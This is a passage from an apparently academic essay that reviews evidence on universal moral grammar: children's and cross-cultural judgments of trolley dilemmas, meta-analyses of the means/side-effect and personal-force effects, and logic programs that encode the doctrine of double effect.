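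The main difficulty is that judgments of intention sometimes depend on moral judgments. Joshua Knobe (2003) described a company chairman who starts a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will harm the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. Among those who read that the programme would help the environment, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. If people judge an act intentional partly because they think it was bad, intention cannot fully explain why they think it was bad.

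Cushman and Young's proposal is also closer to Mikhail's than it may seem. In both, people first work out the causes and intentions behind an act and then apply a rule to the result. The proposals differ on how much the rule contains and whether it needs to be innate.

### Evidence from children

Evidence from adults alone cannot show whether a moral ability is innate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a reasoning puzzle used by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. Most people make mistakes when they test an abstract rule about numbers and colours, but do much better when they have to find out who is breaking a rule against underage drinking. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that evolution has specialised the mind for such rules. But adults have spent their whole lives noticing who breaks rules, so practice might explain the difference equally well.

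Some young children judge trolley cases roughly as adults do, despite having had less practice. Bucciarelli (2015), in *Moral dilemmas in females*, reports a study by Pellizzoni and colleagues in which 88% of children aged three to five approved of pulling a cord to redirect the threat, but only 25% approved of pushing a person. In an unpublished study of 30 children aged eight to 12 that Mikhail describes, 93% approved when the battery was a side effect and 40% when it was a means.

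Bucciarelli suspects that the children may have ignored the stories and answered only the final question. Pulling a cord sounds harmless and pushing someone sounds naughty, whatever the reason for doing it. In Mikhail's study, nine of the 15 children who heard about the intended battery rejected it, a result not reliably different from guessing.

Dworazik and colleagues partly avoided this problem when they tested 56 German children aged three to six, along with their mothers. In the stories, a rolling ball threatens to hurt five children. In one version the agent redirects it towards a single child, and in another the agent uses a remote control to drop a child with a backpack into its path. Neither version involves pushing. Children approved of redirecting the ball significantly more often than dropping the child. They did not reliably distinguish dropping the child from pushing the child,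 although their mothers did. This suggests that children learn to object to using someone as a means before they learn to object to physical contact. Levine and Leslie (2022) also concluded, in *Preschoolers Use the Means-Ends Structure of Intention to Make Moral Judgments*, that preschool children judge a harm more harshly when it is a means.

The pattern did not appear clearly in Mexico. Jean-Tron, Garduño-Espinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Early ethics*, gave the same stories to 75 mothers and their children at a hospital in Mexico City. Here are the percentages who approved of acting:

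| Story | Mothers | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect the ball towards one child | 83% | 65% |
| Drop a child through a trapdoor | 60% | 55% |
| Push a child off the bridge | 23% | 45% |

The mothers' answers showed both distinctions clearly. The children's answers came in the same order, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. A nativist can reply that these children may have known more than their answers showed, because they were younger on average than the German children (4.4 years old instead of 5.0) and were questioned in a waiting room. That is plausible, but the same reply would explain away almost any failure by a young child.

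The German mothers and children agreed on 71.1% of the answers, compared with 57.5% for randomly matched pairs. The higher agreement could come from learning or from shared genes, and Jean-Tron and colleagues found no significant agreement on any individual dilemma. If children gradually learned from their mothers, older children should agree with them more, but in Germany they did not. Older German children were more willing than younger ones to push or drop the child, while most mothers refused. Mother–child agreement also mainly bears on why people differ, whereas universal moral grammar concerns what everyone shares. Studying adopted children would better show whether families pass on moral differences through genes or upbringing.

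Children distinguish means from side effects at age three to six, which nativists can argue is too early for learning to explain. Learning theorists can reply that children of three and four already generalise sensibly from a few examples, as they did with the Dalmatians. But nobody has shown that children this age have met enough examples of the right kind, and the results with the Hibbles give some reason for doubt.

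### Evidence from other cultures

Moral codes differ between cultures. Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, mention that the Afar people of Ethiopia value a form of polygamy that Western countries consider wrong. They also review studies in which Indians and Brazilians treated some issues as moral that Americans regarded as matters of convention or personal choice. Universal moral grammar allows for such differences, so the most relevant studies test one principle in many places.

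The largest of these is *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020). In every country, approval of the sacrifice was highest in Switch (81% on average), lower in Loop (72%) and lowest in Footbridge (51%). Approval varied a lot between countries, and was lower where people find it hard to replace their friends and partners. The researchers suggest that refusing to sacrifice someone shows others that you can be trusted, which matters more in such places.

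Universal moral grammar would predict this order of the cases, and a nativist can attribute the differences in level to cultural influences on the same rules. But a universal pattern can also be learned, as people everywhere learn that fire burns. If Cushman and Young are right, people who share ideas of cause and intention will show similar patterns of moral judgment without sharing any innate moral rule. Awad and colleagues attribute the order to basic cognitive processes, which is compatible with either explanation. Their participants were also internet users, who have more in common with each other than the world's population does.

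In *Mayan Morality*, Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) tested people with less exposure to such influences, translating moral dilemmas into Tseltal for a rural Mayan farming community in Mexico. Like people in industrial societies, the villagers judged harm used as a means to be worse than harm caused as a side effect. But they did not judge harmful acts to be worse than harmful omissions, although a more educated and less rural Mayan group did. Follow-up questions showed that the villagers understood the stories and saw acts as playing a greater causal role than omissions.

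Nativists can cite the result for means and side effects as support and treat the difference between acts and omissions as a parameter that cultures set differently. Learning theorists can reply that the villagers may have grown up with more rules about helping each other, which would make them less likely to expect rules to forbid only acts. The result for acts and omissions is a problem for a simple version of Cushman and Young's proposal, because the villagers judged causes much as other people do, but this did not lead them to judge acts worse than omissions. People seem able to learn how much causation matters to a moral verdict.

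The weight people give to intention also varies between societies. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, compared eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, with two Western ones. People in all ten took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account to some extent, but how much varied widely between societies and between kinds of wrongdoing. This is a problem for Mikhail, because his definition of battery includes intention.

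There is some evidence for a nativist reply. In *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies* (2019), McNamara, Willard and colleagues studied people on the Fijian island of Yasawa, whose customs discourage speculating about other people's minds. Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm, but this pattern reversed after the researchers prompted them to think about thoughts. So Yasawans could use intentions in moral judgment, even though they usually gave intentions less weight. This looks like a difference between competence and performance, but it also fits a learned rule that gives more weight to outcomes. People in Ayars and Nichols's experiment came to expect rules about accidents after reading only a few laws of that kind, and growing up with such rules could presumably have a larger effect.

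### Telling an innate rule from an easy one

A rule that every child finds easy to learn could also appear early and universally, so neither fact can settle the question. A better test would compare what children know with the evidence they have had. If children distinguished means from side effects although the adults around them never reacted differently to the two, they could not have learned the distinction from those adults. Linguists have similar evidence from deaf children who, without access to a sign language, invent gestures with their own grammar. Researchers cannot deprive children of moral feedback, but they could record how adults in different communities respond to acts, omissions and side effects. If children's expectations follow the proportions in the recordings, that favours Nichols's account. If children expect the same distinctions everywhere, despite large differences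 in what they hear, that favours an innate rule.

Another test would be to teach children an unnatural rule, such as that harm as a side effect is worse than the same harm as a means. This rule is no more complicated than its opposite, and a researcher can match the number of examples and the number of cases each rule covers. A learner who relied only on the size principle should find the two equally easy to learn. If young children learned the familiar rule from three examples but resisted the reversed one after 30, they would already have to prefer one rule to the other. That preference might itself be an overhypothesis from earlier learning, so it would be most informative to test very young children, or children in places such as the Tseltal villages, where a familiar Western distinction seems to be missing.

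May suggests a test with machines. If an AI system given only the kind of evidence children get failed to learn human moral rules, this would count against Nichols. The system would have to start without built-in moral principles and learn from something like a record of what one child sees and hears. A model trained on millions of adult arguments about ethics would not qualify, because no child gets that evidence. If the system did learn the rules, this would show that the evidence is rich enough for some general learner, contrary to the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus, but not that children learn the same way.

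## What the trolley variants show

Arguments about how children acquire a means principle depend on adults having one. The evidence for this comes mostly from experiments that change one detail of a story and compare people's verdicts. The method works only if nothing else changes, which is hard to achieve in trolley cases.

### From 125 people to 5,000

Mikhail and colleagues' 1998 paper reports three experiments with 125 people aged 18 to 60. Men and women gave much the same verdicts, which matched the researchers' act trees, but participants explained their verdicts in very different ways. They often seemed puzzled by how strong their intuitions were and by how a small change of wording could shift them. The comparison of Switch with Footbridge involved only 40 people, enough to detect a very large difference but not a modest one.

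Hauser and colleagues reached far more people by putting the stories online. From September 2003 to January 2004, each visitor to their website judged three dilemmas and a control story in random order. They dropped the 2.7% who approved of a pointless death in the control story. For the main comparisons, they used only the first story each visitor judged, so that no earlier story could affect the verdict.

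Among the 2,646 people who saw Switch or Footbridge first, 89% accepted Denise turning the train and 11% accepted Frank shoving the man. (May quotes the same study's figures as 85% and 12%.) Among the 2,612 who saw Loop or Man-in-Front first, 56% accepted what Ned does and 72% accepted what Oscar does.

The 16-point gap between Loop and Man-in-Front tests the means principle more cleanly than the 78-point gap between Switch and Footbridge, because Loop and Man-in-Front differ mainly in whether the plan needs the man to be there, while Switch and Footbridge differ in several ways.

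The four cases can be put in order, from the most accepted to the least:

| Step | Approval | Change in points | Means or side effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to Man-in-Front | 89% to 72% | 17 | Side effect in both |
| Man-in-Front to Loop | 72% to 56% | 16 | Side effect becomes means |
| Loop to Footbridge | 56% to 11% | 45 | Means in both |

Mikhail's model permits the acts in Switch and Man-in-Front and forbids those in Loop and Footbridge. But approval falls just as much between Switch and Man-in-Front as between Man-in-Front and Loop, and almost three times as much between Loop and Footbridge. These drops may not measure separate causes, since one factor can strengthen another. Even so, most of the difference in approval between Switch and Footbridge must come from something the model leaves out.

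Besides the size of the gap, the level of approval is a problem for the model, which forbids what Ned does even though a majority accepted it. Mikhail could call this a performance error, but it is awkward for a theory of ordinary judgment to treat most ordinary judgments of a central case as mistakes.

Hauser and colleagues pointed out that the result was also evidence against the early version of Greene's theory. Throwing a switch is impersonal in both stories, so a theory based only on the distinction between personal and impersonal harm predicts no gap.

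Hauser and colleagues sorted participants by nationality, religion, education, age and other traits, and found the gap between Switch and Footbridge in all 36 groups large enough to test. Among the Indian visitors, for instance, 88% accepted Denise's act and none accepted Frank's, though there were only 24 of them. The smaller gap between Loop and Man-in-Front appeared in all 16 groups large enough to test, and ranged from 9 points among people in their forties to 25 among people in their twenties. However, more than four-fifths of those who judged Switch and Footbridge were American, and everyone read the stories in English. These results are better evidence that the pattern is common among English-speaking internet users than that it is universal.

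### Few people tell Ned from Oscar

A 16-point gap between two groups does not show how many individuals would judge the two cases differently. When people judged both Loop and Man-in-Front in one session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues suspected that reading two such similar stories in a row made people feel they should answer them alike. So they wrote to people who had seen only one of the stories and had answered in line with double effect, by either rejecting Loop or accepting Man-in-Front. They asked these people to judge the other story, on average 20 weeks after the first.

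Of the 207 who replied, only 33% accepted Oscar's act and rejected Ned's, although the researchers had picked them because their first answer was the one the means principle predicts. Some of the rest may have remembered the earlier story and wanted to be consistent, but after 20 weeks this seems unlikely to explain most of their answers. If the principle is part of everyone's moral grammar, it usually makes no difference to the verdict in the case designed to isolate it.

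The 68 people who judged the two cases differently had to explain why. Of the 23 usable answers, three were adequate, so the true share of people who could explain the difference might be anywhere between 2% and 34%. For Switch and Footbridge, 41% of those who had read moral philosophy gave an adequate reason, compared with 27% of the others.

Hauser and colleagues considered whether people might do better if they could choose from a list of principles. They thought this would prove little, because people may just pick whichever one fits a verdict they have already reached. That is a fair point, but it means researchers have no easy way to tell an unconscious principle from one that people never used.

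### Failures to find the Loop effect

Other studies comparing Loop and Man-in-Front have had mixed results. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) compares four studies that asked for a yes-or-no verdict. Mikhail found that 48% accepted Loop and 62% accepted Man-in-Front, a gap much like the one in the online study. Zimmerman (2013) found 89% acceptance for both cases, and May found 77% for both in an unpublished study. In the 42-country study, a clear majority also accepted turning the train in Loop.

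Three further studies asked people to rate the act on a scale. In Waldmann and Dieterich's (2007) experiment, which May describes, people tended to accept turning the trolley in a version of Loop. The victims in their stories were injured rather than killed, but if people object to harm as a means, they should still have rated Loop somewhat differently from a case like Switch, and they did not. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2008) also found that people tended not to think turning the trolley in Loop was wrong. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, gave Loop to 152 people and Man-in-Front to 74, and found no significant difference between the ratings.

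Waldmann and Dieterich suggested that the wording explains the original result. Only Ned's story calls the victim a heavy object, so people might be reacting to a description that treats him as a thing. Greene and colleagues accept this explanation for why their result differed from the earlier ones. It is plausible, but their experiment does not prove it, because they also rewrote the rest of the story and recruited people in public places in New York and Boston. A better test would change only the phrase "heavy object."

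A study can also miss a real effect because it has too few participants. Researchers often express a difference between two groups' ratings in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. By the usual conversion, Hauser and colleagues' 16-point gap equals about 0.39 standard deviations. Feltz and May give the results of the three rating studies in these units, with the range of values that each result allows:

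| Study | Estimated effect of harm as a means | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Waldmann and Dieterich | 0.11 | −0.33 to 0.54 |
| Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.04 to 0.74 |
| Greene and colleagues, Loop pair | −0.02 | −0.30 to 0.26 |

Most participants in the study by Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues accepted turning the trolley in Loop, but they still judged harm as a means more harshly, by about as much as the visitors to Hauser's website did, so the study is not really a failed replication. Waldmann and Dieterich's experiment was too small to settle the question, because its range includes both zero and 0.39. Only the study by Greene and colleagues gives real evidence against an effect as large as the original one.

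### What 101 studies show together

Feltz and May combined 101 published and unpublished studies, with 24,058 participants, that compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect. Judgments of the two differed by 0.57 standard deviations when the same people judged both kinds of case, and by 0.87 when different people judged each kind. Feltz and May found no sign of publication bias.

These averages combine two groups of studies with very different results. In many of the studies, the agent touches the victim when the harm is a means but not when it is a side effect, as in Footbridge and Switch. Feltz and May separated these studies from the others. The last row of the table uses odds ratios. In the online study, the odds of approval were about 2.6 to 1 for Man-in-Front and 1.3 to 1 for Loop, an odds ratio of 2. The odds ratio for Switch and Footbridge is about 65.

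| How people gave their verdicts | Effect when the stories also differ in contact | Effect when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, same people judge both | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Ratings, different people judge each | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Yes or no (odds ratio) | About 7 | 2.2 |

(Feltz and May print an odds ratio of 19.48 where the table has 7. That seems to be a slip, because the figure it comes from lies outside its own confidence interval, and the interval and the test statistic both imply a value of about 7.)

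Without physical contact, the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect has a small but real effect on verdicts. The odds ratio of 2.2 is close to the original Loop result, so that disputed finding is fairly typical. The larger effects in the studies with contact do not show that contact makes people more sensitive to means, because those studies change both factors at once and people might object to each independently.

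Feltz and May discuss several interpretations of the small remaining effect. A sceptic could treat it as a performance error and leave the means principle out of the theory. A defender could say that contact helps people notice that the victim is being used as a means, just as open eyes help people notice that something is red without making it red. But defenders of double effect have not usually claimed that the distinction is hard to notice, so this reply changes their theory.

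Another possibility is that only some people draw the distinction. If it made a difference of one standard deviation for half the population and none for the other half, the average would be about 0.5 standard deviations. This would fit well with the one-third of people who separated Ned from Oscar after 20 weeks. It would not fit universal moral grammar unless the theory's defenders could explain why an innate principle is active in only some people.

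The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect also seems to reach beyond violence. In one of Feltz and May's illustrations, spilled bleach is about to ruin five rare books. Many people find it acceptable to divert the bleach even though it will then flow onto a single rare book, but less acceptable to divert it with someone's beloved book. There are too few studies of property and money to say whether the effect is stronger there than in stories about death.

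### Muscles

Pushing someone off a bridge involves being near him, touching him and moving him with one's own strength. To test which of these factors people object to, Greene and colleagues wrote four versions of Footbridge. An agent called Joe pushes the man with his hands in the first version and with a pole in the second. In the third he stands beside the man and opens a trapdoor with a switch, and in the fourth he does this from a distance. Each participant judged one version on a nine-point scale.

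Neither distance nor touch made a significant difference, and people judged pushing with a pole about as bad as pushing by hand. Personal force did matter, because people judged pushing with the pole less acceptable than opening the trapdoor from the same spot, by 0.40 standard deviations. A second experiment, with 91 people, used a story in which a speedboat passenger who cannot swim must go overboard to save five others. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 4 (permissible), people rated pushing him out by hand 2.28, pushing him with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he tumbled off the back 3.30.

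In Mikhail's model, all of these cases are purposeful batteries and are forbidden, so personal force should not matter. The law also makes no distinction between killing with a pole and killing with a trapdoor. The effect of personal force is the clearest evidence from the trolley variants that people's verdicts depend on something a legal analysis ignores.

Joe uses the man as a means in every version of Footbridge, so Greene and colleagues next tested whether force matters when the harm is a side effect. In one story, Joe has to run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, knowing that he will knock a man off on the way. In another, he has to push the man aside to get past. People judged pushing the man aside significantly less acceptable than the collision, Loop or Man-in-Front. Their judgments of those three did not differ significantly, although in the collision Joe uses his own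 muscles, touches the man and causes his fall.

To see whether this held more widely, Greene and colleagues reanalysed the 19 stories about harmful acts from Cushman and colleagues' 2006 study, in which 4 again meant permissible and lower scores were closer to forbidden:

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| Means | 3.58 | 2.92 |

Force lowered the rating when the harm was a means but did not significantly change it when the harm was a side effect. In these stories, harm as a means lowered the rating by 1.61 with force and by 0.67 even without it. Each condition had only three to six stories, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

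Greene and colleagues suggest that part of the mind checks plans for movement and rejects any plan to intentionally harm someone by applying one's own force directly. The idea resembles Greene's later myopic module. This proposal explains why force and means interact in people's judgments, which would be a coincidence if people applied separate rules about each. Greene and colleagues left open whether throwing someone, or pulling instead of pushing, counts as personal force.

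One of their results fits this explanation poorly. People rated opening the trapdoor at about 5 on the nine-point scale, the same as pushing a man aside to reach a switch. The push should have been rated worse, because it combines force with a harmful step that the plan needs, while the trapdoor involves no force. The researchers speculate that dropping a man is an additional intended harm, an idea they take from Mikhail, and that pushing someone out of the way is not really using him. Both suggestions rely on finer distinctions about the structure of the act, of the kind an act tree represents.

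### Forty-five countries

The trapdoor, pole and speedboat experiments were American. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, 2022) repeated them with 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters.

Personal force lowered ratings in all three cultural clusters. In the trolley stories, it lowered them by 0.85 points on a nine-point scale in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. The speedboat stories gave similar results. The researchers call the effect culturally universal, but caution that their participants were mostly young, educated and online, and included no hunter-gatherers.

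The study used a larger part of the sample to test whether force affects ratings more when the harm is a means than when it is a side effect. In the trolley stories, the Western cluster clearly showed this pattern, with force lowering ratings by 1.2 points more when the harm was a means. The results for the other two clusters were inconclusive. The threshold for strong evidence, set in advance, was that the data be at least ten times more likely with an effect than without one. The ratio was 9.4 for the Southern cluster and 0.6 for the Eastern.

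The difference between clusters looks cultural, but the Southern and Eastern samples were also much smaller. The study needed 1,800 people per cluster after exclusions and had 2,971 in the Western cluster, 690 in the Southern and 323 in the Eastern. It had excluded 81% of the full sample, mostly because more than half of all participants already knew about such dilemmas. When the researchers included those people, the evidence for the pattern became very strong in the Southern cluster, and with no exclusions at all it was also strong in the Eastern cluster. The speedboat stories showed the pattern only in the Western cluster, whichever exclusions were applied. Those stories were written for Americans, and more participants in the Eastern and Southern clusters found them confusing.

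Bago and colleagues also compared Switch with the trapdoor version of Footbridge, which involves no personal force. People in every cluster judged opening the trapdoor worse. The two cases differ in more than whether the death is a means or a side effect, since opening a trapdoor creates a threat and turning a trolley redirects one. But the result shows that personal force cannot be the only reason people condemn Frank.

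### Waving and beckoning

In a more recent pair of stories, students were much less willing to cause a death as a means of saving others than as a side effect, even though neither story involved force. The philosopher Peter Railton asked his ethics students to imagine a trolley heading for five workers who can't see it. In Wave, the agent can wave the five off the track, but another worker will see the gesture, step onto the track and die. In Beckon, the agent can beckon to a large man on the far side, who will step forward and stop the trolley with his body. About 87% of the students would wave and 42% would beckon. Railton thought that beckoning betrays the victim's trust, and 79% of his students said they would trust a roommate less for doing it.

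McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *To beckon or not to beckon*, noticed that the stories also differ in whether the man is a means. They added a version in which waving kills him as a means and one in which beckoning kills him as a side effect, and gave all four versions to 305 students at the University of Limerick. Whether the man was a means had a very large effect on the students' judgments, while the gesture had none.

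The effect size in McHugh and colleagues' stories was 0.57, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. On the same measure, the online study found 0.17 for Loop and Man-in-Front and 0.78 for Switch and Footbridge. The result from the stories supports the means principle much more strongly than anything from Loop, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that the principle needs personal force to have much effect.

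It's not clear why these stories work so much better. Perhaps it is easier to see that beckoning uses the man, since the agent directs the gesture at him, while Ned only throws a switch. Mikhail could then say that many people don't notice that the man is used as a means in Loop. Or people may dislike luring a man to his death for some other reason. This is close to Railton's view, and students in the Limerick study did think less of a friend or partner who used the man as a means. The students also read all four stories together, so they may have guessed what the researchers were interested in.

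Another of Railton's stories is hard for both Mikhail's and Greene's theories to explain. A suicide bomber is running towards the closing doors of a crowded bus, and the agent can push a large man onto him, which will kill both men and save five passengers. The push uses personal force and uses the man as a means, so both theories predict that most people will reject it, but most of Railton's students accepted it. 49% said they would trust a roommate more for doing it. His classes were small, with at most 45 students answering, but if the result holds up, neither theory has the right list of factors.

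### Which principles people can state

In Cushman and colleagues' 2006 study, participants each rated 30 test stories. They judged harm more harshly when it resulted from action, involved physical contact or served as a means to an end, but they generally cited only action and contact when explaining their verdicts.

If Greene and colleagues are right about the experiments with the pole and the oar, people respond to the agent's use of his own strength, not to whether he touches the victim. People who say that Frank's act is worse because he touches the man would then be close to the operative principle but mistaken about what it is. Touching someone and using one's own strength on them nearly always go together in everyday life, so these people would have little reason to notice the mistake.

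This finding supports the linguistic analogy's distinction between operative and express principles, and extends it to a principle that people seemed able to state. It gives less support to Mikhail's particular principles. The principle about means, which people fail to mention, also has a small effect in most of the stories without contact. People may leave it out because it works unconsciously, or because it played little part in their verdict. The experiments on justification cannot easily distinguish these explanations, except in the very few people who judged two cases differently when they differed only in whether the harm was a means.

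### How people divide up an act

All these experiments assume that participants understand the stories as the researchers do. If many people don't see Ned's plan as depending on the man, a weak Loop effect would reflect their failure to build the right structural description, and their moral rules could still be the ones Mikhail describes.

Sydney Levine, Alan Leslie and Mikhail tested structural descriptions directly in *The Mental Representation of Human Action* (2018). They used act trees to predict which sentences about a story people would accept, much as a linguist tests the structure of a sentence by seeing which rearrangements sound right. People's answers for two classic dilemmas largely supported the trees. Some results were surprising, and they ran three more studies to explore them.

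Other evidence points the same way, including Cushman and Young's finding that harm seems more intentional when it is a means than when it is a side effect. Feltz and May use such results to reject the idea that people judge the Loop cases only slightly differently because a bad side effect also seems intentional. They add that if this were so, people should condemn Ned and Oscar equally, but in the studies that found no gap, people mostly accepted what both men do.

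So people seem to represent the difference between means and side effects. That is good evidence for the moral grammar argument's claim about structured representation, which most of the critics accept anyway. It doesn't show how much weight people give the difference, which seems to be less than Mikhail's model requires.

### Order, wording and realism

The order of the stories can change people's verdicts. Liao and colleagues (2012) found that people's view of Loop depends on which trolley case they judged before it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that professional philosophers were no less prone to order effects than other people. Hauser and colleagues avoided this problem by using only each participant's first verdict. Many studies with rating scales instead give each participant a long series of stories. May adds that a series of matched pairs could prompt people to answer as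 the researchers hope.

Wording also affects moral judgments. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis, pooled 146 experiments that described the same outcome in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. When different people saw each description, their judgments differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. In studies of the same design, Feltz and May found a slightly smaller difference, 0.41, between harm as a means and harm as a side effect when there was no contact. An unintended difference in wording, like the "heavy object" in Ned's story, could therefore produce an effect as large as the one researchers are looking for.

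Participants may also doubt the stories. Some of the people Hauser and colleagues asked to explain their judgments objected that a man's body cannot stop a train. Greene and colleagues asked participants to suspend disbelief, excluded the 31 who said they couldn't, and asked the rest how things would probably turn out in reality. Those who expected a worse result than the one in the story also judged the act less acceptable, but they may have predicted that result to justify a verdict they had already reached. Personal force still affected judgments after the researchers controlled for these expectations.

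Hauser and colleagues defend artificial cases by comparing them to the black and white gratings that vision scientists use. Nobody looks at gratings in daily life, but they isolate one feature at a time. Hauser and colleagues accept that such cases cover only a fragment of moral psychology, and that their study concerns what people judge to be right, not what they would do.

### The finding against Hauser

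In September 2012, the US Office of Research Integrity found that Hauser had fabricated and falsified data and misdescribed his methods. He had resigned from Harvard the year before, and he neither admitted nor denied the misconduct. The finding covered experiments on monkeys, including those in a 2002 paper on whether cotton-top tamarins can learn patterns of syllables, but not the online studies of moral judgment.

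The gap between Switch and Footbridge does not depend on his data, because many unconnected groups have found it. The Loop result does to some extent, because his study is by far the largest of the four that asked for yes-or-no verdicts. But Mikhail found a gap of similar size, and the average of the studies without contact is close to it. Much of the evidence that people cannot state the means principle also comes from his study and the 2006 study, which he co-authored, but Mikhail and colleagues had reported the same inability in 1998 without him.

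### The factors compared

The last column of the table lists the theories that predict each effect. It leaves out learning theories because children could in principle learn any of these patterns from adults who already judge that way.

| Factor | Size | How well it replicates | Which position predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that separates Switch from Footbridge | 89% against 11% approval | Very well | Both Mikhail's model and Greene's theory |
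| Harm as a means, without contact | Small on average (0.24 to 0.41 standard deviations), but large in the waving and beckoning stories | Unevenly; several studies of Loop find nothing | Mikhail's model, which leads one to expect a larger effect; Greene's theory expects a small one |
| Personal force, when the harm is a means | 0.29 to 0.51 standard deviations in the trolley stories across three regions | Well, in 45 countries | Greene's theory; Mikhail's model predicts no effect |
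| Personal force, when the harm is a side effect | None detected | Tested mainly in American samples | Both, since neither forbids the act |
| Extra effect of force and means together | 1.2 points out of nine in Western countries | Clearly in the West, uncertainly elsewhere | Greene's theory |
| Touching the victim, apart from force | None detected | Consistently, in the few direct tests | Both; it counts against the reason people give |
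| Acting instead of omitting | Often small on rating scales | Well in Western samples, but absent among rural Tseltal speakers | Mikhail's model, when the act is a battery; Cushman and Young's account, through judgments of cause |
| Positive or negative wording | 0.50 standard deviations | Moderate on average across 146 experiments | Neither; moral grammarians would call it a performance error |

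## Writing the rules into a program

Several research groups have written the principle of double effect into software, and their programs mostly give the verdicts it implies. But a person first has to describe each situation in terms the program can process.

Mikhail wrote his definition of battery as a formula partly with a view to machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into machines. A programmer who starts from the formula still has to work out how a program could recognise its elements. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, judged Mikhail's treatment of double effect too informal to automate.

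### A vocabulary for moral choices

In *A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology*, DeBellis (2018) represented moral grammar as an ontology, a structured vocabulary that software can search and reason with. The ontology starts with agents, events and states, and adds a class of moral choices, each with at least two alternatives and at most one decision. He encoded more than 40 scenarios by hand, including one in which a trolley either swerves and hits one hiker or kills five.

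Each moral system in the ontology is a rule for choosing between alternatives. The utilitarian rule picks the alternative with the higher average well-being, and the fairness rule picks the one with the smaller spread. Suppose one policy takes one unit of well-being from each of 95% of people and gives the other 5% a hundred units each, while another gives everybody four units. The averages are 4.05 and 4, so the utilitarian rule picks the first policy. The standard deviations are about 22 and 0, so the fairness rule picks the second.

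DeBellis also lists the golden rule, Kant's categorical imperative and kin selection, but not the doctrine of double effect. His diagram of the trolley choice shows the two outcomes but not how each comes about, so it could not distinguish Switch from Loop. He hopes the ontology will one day supply norms for autonomous software, but so far it only provides a notation for many moral systems, without modeling one that everybody shares.

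### Labelling the killing

Pereira and Saptawijaya (2009) encoded double effect in *Modelling morality with prospective logic*. They wrote a small logic program, a list of facts and if-then rules, for each of six trolley cases. For Footbridge, the facts are that John is human, heavy and standing near the agent. The rules are roughly that a person the agent shoves lands on the track, anything heavy on the track stops the train, and a human on the track dies. The program works out the outcome of each available action.

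The program then needs each killing classified as intentional or unintentional. In the five cases where something has to stop or slow the train, the programmers use a rule that classifies the killing as intentional if that thing is a human, and any death as unintentional if it is an inanimate object. In Switch, where nothing has to stop the train, they label the death unintentional directly. The program discards every action that involves an intentional killing and picks the remaining action with the fewest deaths.

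The program forbids the agent's act in Footbridge, in Loop and in a case where a switch drops a man off the bridge. It permits the act in Switch, in Man-in-Front and in a case where a switch collapses the bridge with a man on it. Pereira and Saptawijaya set out to match these verdicts, which they took from Mikhail's results. The target verdict for Loop is doubtful, since about half of Mikhail's participants and most people in larger samples accepted the act.

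The rules also produce answers for cases beyond the original six. When the programmers added a rock to the footbridge next to John, the program chose to shove the rock.

They also encoded the principle of triple effect, which the philosopher Frances Kamm uses to defend turning the train in Loop. On her view, Ned turns the train *because* it will hit the man, but not *in order to* hit him. In the program's version of this case, the side track may be empty, and the agent can then shove a man onto it. The program bans a different label, so it permits turning the train towards a man already there but forbids the shove. The programmers, not the program, worked out which of the two cases counts as "in order to".

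### Deleting the harm

A label only covers cases its author has thought of. A more general way to test whether a harm is a means is to delete it from the description and see whether the good outcome still follows.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a logic that can express what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. Their two trolley cases, versions of Switch and Footbridge with two people to save instead of five, take 39 and 38 formulas. These include rules for how trolleys move and a statement that the agent ought to save the two people. The programmers also set the value of a death at −1 and require the net benefit to exceed 0.5. The program derives the agent's intention to save the two people from the duty to save them. It then checks whether any rule forbids the act, whether the net benefit exceeds the threshold, whether the agent intends a good effect and no bad one, and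 whether any bad effect is a means to a good one.

For this last check, the program removes every formula that mentions anyone or anything involved in the harm. In Switch, the trolley still turns if the man on the side track is absent, and the two people live. In Footbridge, nothing stops the trolley if the man is absent, and the two people die. The program therefore permits the first act and forbids the second, taking less than three seconds for each. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not run Loop, but their test would forbid it, since without the man the trolley would loop back to the people on the main track.

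They call their definition of a means "far from perfect". One problem is that removing everything that mentions the victim can remove too much, so two descriptions of the same scene can give different results. If the programmer of Man-in-Front writes that the heavy object is on the side track and that the man is in front of it, the test correctly treats his death as a side effect. But if the programmer records the object's position only as "behind the man", the test deletes that position along with the man. Nothing then slows the train, so the test treats the man as a means.

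Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, avoid this problem by changing one fact at a time. HERA is a software library that can judge the same situation by several ethical principles. The programmer draws each situation as a causal diagram made of yes-or-no variables, and supplies:

- the available actions and their possible consequences
- an equation for each consequence, giving what makes it true
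- a number for how good or bad each action and consequence is
- a list of what the agent intends by each action

To test whether a harm is a means, the program sets the harm to false, leaves the other equations unchanged, and recalculates. If the good consequence disappears, the harm is a means.

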